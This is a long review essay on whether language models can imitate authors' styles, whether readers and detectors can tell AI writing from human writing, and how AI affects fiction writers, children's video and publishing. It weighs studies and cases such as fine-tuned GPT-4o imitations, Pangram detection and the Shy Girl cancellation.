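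Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, extends this to first drafts. He argues that people who have ChatGPT produce their first drafts are changing writing into "not writing, but something else". He doesn't blame only machines. Long before ChatGPT, his students, trained on five-paragraph essays, handed in what he called "writing-related simulations", full of long words they didn't quite understand. He accepts that automated text has uses, but thinks it offers almost nothing to writing itself.

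Several commentators have made points that support Marche. In the same post, Warner quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who finds AI a fantastic tool for good writers and adds that "writing may not be thinking for everyone". The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, who admits he hasn't read Warner's book, says his own ideas change more often when he is speaking. Seng complains that Warner idealizes writing, basing his view mostly on literary and academic work, and overlooks what skilful prompting can do. Marche's own novel is an example, since he worked out its plot before any program wrote a sentence.

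A moving counterexample is Vauhini Vara's "Ghosts", which *The automatic muse*, a post on the blog Rough Type, discusses at length. Vara, an accomplished writer, had never been able to write about her sister's death. She gave GPT-3 a few sentences about her sister's illness, let it continue, and returned to the subject over several sessions until she began to find the words. Warner would expect the machine's drafts to replace her own writing, but they helped her to start it.

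Warner argues persuasively that a writer who skips the draft loses one of the places where ideas change, though his opponents show that there are others. Neither argument justifies calling the writing of sentences "low-level work". Vara didn't treat it as a chore to give to a machine, and Marche himself spent much of 2023 fussing over his sentences.

### Stein and the low end

Stein enjoyed Marche's essay and was impressed by the passages in it, but he complained that it dwelt on what he called the high end of the technology, such as new works "by" Jane Austen or P. G. Wodehouse, and ignored the low end, such as children's video. He could imagine a good version of such video, like the book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* that adapts its stories to a child's life and helps her develop, but he thought a bad version more likely because it already existed. The writer James Bridle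 had described YouTube videos that seemed to recombine popular elements at random, and feared that people were using the platform to frighten and traumatize children "automatically and at scale".

Stein argued that a video earning a couple of cents per view is worth making only if it costs almost nothing, and that autoplay and recommendations will bring it viewers whether or not it is good. Cheaper scripts and animation would therefore produce more of the worst material first. He wondered what would happen once such videos were personalized for each child and as well written as a Stephenson novel.

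Five years after Marche's essay, AI content is plentiful but poor. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (Zhang 张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily about AI junk video and children, describes a clip in which a wolf cub, a tiger cub and a kid goat hatch from eggs. Language models write the scripts for such videos, and other programs supply the pictures, voices and music. One channel of road-safety videos for children opened in April 2025 and uploaded more than 4,000 in about a year, or roughly ten a day. The video company Kapwing counted 278 popular channels devoted to low-quality AI video, not all of it for children, with 63 billion views between them. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube has terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, and that people who make videos without showing their faces say the crackdown hurts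 them too.

Stein was right about the incentives, although the videos also depend on image and voice programs that didn't come from GPT-3. He objects to Marche's emphasis and doesn't dispute the claims about style. Marche could answer that "every field that uses language" includes children's television, and that he wrote about routine commercial prose only weeks later. But the sender of the shipping memo in Marche's example still means something, while the makers of the egg video seem to have wanted only views. Mollick makes a similar complaint about AI-written posts in the passage Warner quotes, calling them "meaning-shaped attention vampires" because the reader works to decode them and finds nothing there.

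Marche has also accused his critics of contradicting themselves by calling AI art garbage while also saying it will destroy creativity. By Stein's argument, both could be true, because garbage that costs nothing to make can crowd out better work even if no one prefers it.

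## Evidence since 2021 on style, readers and writers

Marche and his critics based their arguments on a few passages, most of them hand-picked. Researchers have since run larger tests, many of them blind, of how well models imitate authors and whether readers notice. There is less evidence on writers' working lives.

### Can a model reproduce an author's style?

The most direct test is Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree. Both groups imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed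 summary of what the passage should contain. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

In the prompted version of the test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the writers. For the fine-tuned version, the team bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's words. They excluded the passage used in the test from the training data.

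The judges compared one human and one AI passage at a time without knowing which was which. The 28 writers acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. This is how often each group chose the AI passage:

| Judges | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
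| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper gives its main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. If judges choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is (p/(1 − p))², so 74% becomes roughly 8. The percentages above for fine-tuned models come directly from the paper, and those for prompted models were calculated from its odds ratios using the same formula.

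Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. GPT-4o was one of the three models that lost to the human writers when prompted, but it beat them after extra training, which cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text. It beat them on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and authors with more published text were no easier to imitate. This suggests that training on the right books matters more than the "brute computational power" Marche credited in 2021.

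Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed clichés. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between a detector judging a passage machine-made and experts disliking it, and afterwards for almost none. So Fraser's complaint that the machine's Kafka was clichéd fits prompted models better than fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also quote Vauhini Vara's description of ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". The original GPT-3 had not been trained as a polite assistant, which may have helped Marche in 2021.

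General readers were easier to please, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, examined the reasons judges gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

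The result has limits. The AI passages beat other people's imitations of Atwood, not Atwood's own writing. Both the models and the writers worked from summaries of the authors' own passages, so neither had to decide what to write about. The fine-tuned models were trained on all of an author's books, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before. The result for the fine-tuned models rests on 30 AI passages, one per author, though this means the team did not pick the best of several attempts.

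Prompted imitations do worse in studies that use software as the judge. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked the same three models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, giving only the poet's name and a topic. Classifiers easily separated the imitations from the real poems. The most useful clue was perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, because the machine's poems were more predictable than the poets'. By the paper's word counts, Claude's 300 imitations of Whitman used fewer than half as many different words as 300 real Whitman poems of similar total length, though GPT-4o's came close to his range.

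Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. An imitation passed if software rated it as close to the reviewer's own writing as two texts by one person usually are. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. It reproduced about 700 sentences word for word under each of two prompts, while the reviewers themselves repeated 58. The other five models passed 0% to 2.5% of the time. Reviewers who wrote consistently were easier to imitate, but having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Neither this study nor Alsadhan's gave human imitators the same test, which a good parodist might also fail.

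For short passages, the evidence favours Marche fairly strongly when the model is fine-tuned on the author's books, but it favours his critics when the model has only a prompt, which is how he worked in 2021, at least when expert readers are the judges. Newer models may do better from a prompt. None of these studies tested anything as long as a chapter.

### Can readers tell?

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell if a news article was written by a person or a model. People were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles, compared with 50% for guessing, and 88% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model. Only 12% of answers were right for the most convincing article, which described a split in the United Methodist Church.

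Ordinary readers have done little better since at telling AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on this question, includes one in which 63 German university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that training raises people's accuracy only to about 55%. It also describes a poetry experiment in which readers scored 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. These results make Marche's reaction to the "Kubla Khan" ending less surprising.

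*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes from 1,054 participants that people can't distinguish AI news from human news. This result deserves less weight because about 98% of the texts were machine-made, which leaves very little human writing to compare. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would produce at least 5,270 judgements, but the paper counts 2,318.

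People who often use AI for writing are much better at recognising AI articles than people who rarely or never do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them by AI. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI. Five frequent users identified 92.7% in the same test and rarely mistook human articles for AI. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised. They knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". Still, one of the five identified only 16.7% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the disguised ones.

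It is less clear whether such people could spot a fine-tuned imitation of a novelist. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert writers after telling them which passages AI had written. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

In a New York Times quiz in March 2026, readers chose which of two short passages read better (FlowingData, 2026). Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text. The quiz is sometimes taken as a detection test, but people can prefer a passage and still guess correctly where it came from.

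AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, now identify ordinary chatbot prose far better than most readers do. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the detector Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents, with a false-positive rate of 0.00%. In *Style Wars* (2026), the Princeton historian D. Graham Burnett calls Pangram a "gamechanger" for teachers.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' test, an earlier version of Pangram detected 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The detection rate of its rival GPTZero fell from 91% to zero. A low false-positive rate and a good score on ordinary AI prose would not help much against somebody willing to spend $81 on fine-tuning.

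Detectors are also less dependable when a person and a program have both worked on a text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, which should all count as human. Both programs rarely labeled these essays "AI". The false-positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, and for GPTZero it rose about tenfold once they also accepted low-confidence results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two programs on 1,000 articles and found 118 disagreements. In 108 of those, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human.

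The evidence strongly suggests that most readers can't tell AI-generated text from human writing. Some practised readers apparently can, though the evidence for this comes from only five people and covers only nonfiction. Detection software reliably identifies unedited chatbot text but does poorly on text from fine-tuned models.

### Accusations in publishing

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after an analysis flagged it as about 78% AI-generated. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first commercially published novel cancelled over AI allegations. Ballard had originally self-published the book. Marche reports in *The Guardian* that she denied using AI and said an acquaintance who edited that version had used it.

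A detector can't settle that question, because it examines only the text, not who produced it. She also describes a human draft that a program later altered, and detectors handle that kind of mixture worst. A figure as high as 78% would imply very heavy editing, but it doesn't identify the editor.

Marche concluded instead from the case that readers and editors apparently didn't mind the prose until somebody pointed out the AI, which fits the blind tests. They may still have been right to mind afterwards, since people may reasonably care who wrote a novel as well as how it reads.

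The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien lost his Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, in October 2026 after accusations that he had used AI to write *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), Dancey-Downs reports in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, a November article in Prospect. Orélien, who had won the Prix du roman Fnac, denied using AI in his writing but said he had used it for research. He also admitted to plagiarism in earlier work, which damages his credibility but is not evidence that he used a chatbot to write the book.

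In a third case, readers accused Jamir Nazir, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI, partly because of odd lines such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". According to Dancey-Downs, the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that he had not used AI, and made him the overall winner. Strange prose is weak evidence of AI use, because chatbots' usual fault is being predictable.

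### Does AI help writers or displace them?

In *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the novelist Christopher Sorrentino describes in detail how LLMs helped him. Sorrentino, who has written seven books, had given up on two novels that struck him as stale and cautious. He began playing with InferKit, an early text generator, and then with ChatGPT, and found he was enjoying himself again.

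Sorrentino's method is slow. For a story called "Almost Infinite", he suggested a scene to GPT-4 in which eight people choose their seats at a holiday meal. He had it write a draft and then about 20 versions in different styles, and he kept eight and revised them line by line. "Housewife Studies", which is about 20 pages long, came from more than 80 pages of exchanges with GPT-2. GPT-2's output included a man named Lance, whom Sorrentino had not invented. He asked for more about Lance and made the missing man important to the story.

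Marche wanted software that could produce good prose, but Sorrentino wants mistakes and goes back to older models to get them. One of his doubts is whether he is abdicating responsibility when GPT generates most of a draft. He answers that he chooses what to keep, change and add.

Most of the fourteen writers in *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 feature in the Australian literary magazine Kill Your Darlings, refuse to use AI for prose. Yassmin Abdel-Magied, who is also an engineer, runs open-source models for proofreading, notes on structure and preliminary research. She calls them a waste of time for ideas or sentences, because that is "the fun part of this job". Sorrentino also writes for fun, but he had stopped enjoying writing without AI. Emily Gale's objection is unusual because she thinks AI is "quite good". She expects writers to become dependent on it because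 it is much easier than doing the work themselves.

These published authors are describing their own habits, so their accounts can't show what AI does for writers on average. They also learned to write without it. Anna Goldsworthy, another of the fourteen, asks how a young writer can develop a style when AI is always involved.

Marche has the same worry. In his 2026 article he cites "a recent survey" in which 86% of college students said they used AI regularly, and adds that the other 14% are lying. He doesn't name the survey, and regular use could mean anything from looking up a date to handing in a whole essay. The study of admissions essays is better evidence on writing because it relies on detectors rather than on what students admit. Its main result, according to its title, is that AI-written essays are widespread but penalized. Universities are reacting faster than Marche predicted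 in 2022, when he expected it to take them ten years. Burnett reports that Princeton's faculty voted in 2026 to have staff supervise exams, which had long relied on the university's 133-year-old honour code.

The evidence suggests that AI fiction is less varied than human fiction. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had five models write their own versions. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. The researchers scored every story on 304 features, such as how often it jumps in time. Even without the features related to style, a classifier scored 93.2% at telling human stories from AI ones. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow one tidy plot, and they resembled one another more than the human stories did.

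Some of that gap arises because the comparison sets many human authors against five models. But readers would face the same imbalance if most writers relied on the same few programs. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews earlier research and similarly concludes that AI-generated literature is "both shallow and narrow". One study it covers found that larger models were sometimes less varied than smaller ones. Sorrentino's stories show that a writer can work against this narrowness, though it took him 80 pages of transcript.

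Russell and colleagues report that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated, and that the figure had risen 41% in a year. Some readers are generating fiction instead of buying it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that more than a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. People whose chats are in a public dataset may not be typical users, and some of what they generate probably replaces free fan fiction rather than novels they would have bought.

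The effect on writers' income is harder to determine. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that their MFA-trained writers would charge $25,000 for 100,000 words, compared with a median of $81 to fine-tune a model and generate the same amount of raw text. The $81 doesn't cover the work of turning that text into a book, which can be considerable, as *Death of an Author* showed. It is also a production cost and doesn't measure what any writer has lost. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite a study of creative firms in which AI changed people's roles without replacing them and made the human contribution harder to see.

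Opinions also differ on which writers are most at risk. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by 13 authors, Judge Chhabria suggested that AI books would do little harm to someone like Agatha Christie but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are in danger too, because readers liked the imitations of distinctive voices so much. The judge's view seems more plausible for now, because those readers didn't know which passages were AI, whereas someone shopping for a Christie novel looks for her name. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that their results might change if readers knew.

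There is evidence that AI can help experienced writers, but it consists mostly of individual accounts. The evidence that AI narrows the range of fiction is stronger, at least when models write alone. Displacement of human authors looks likely in cheap self-published fiction, where the volume is rising fastest, but a rising number of AI books doesn't show how many human authors are selling fewer copies.
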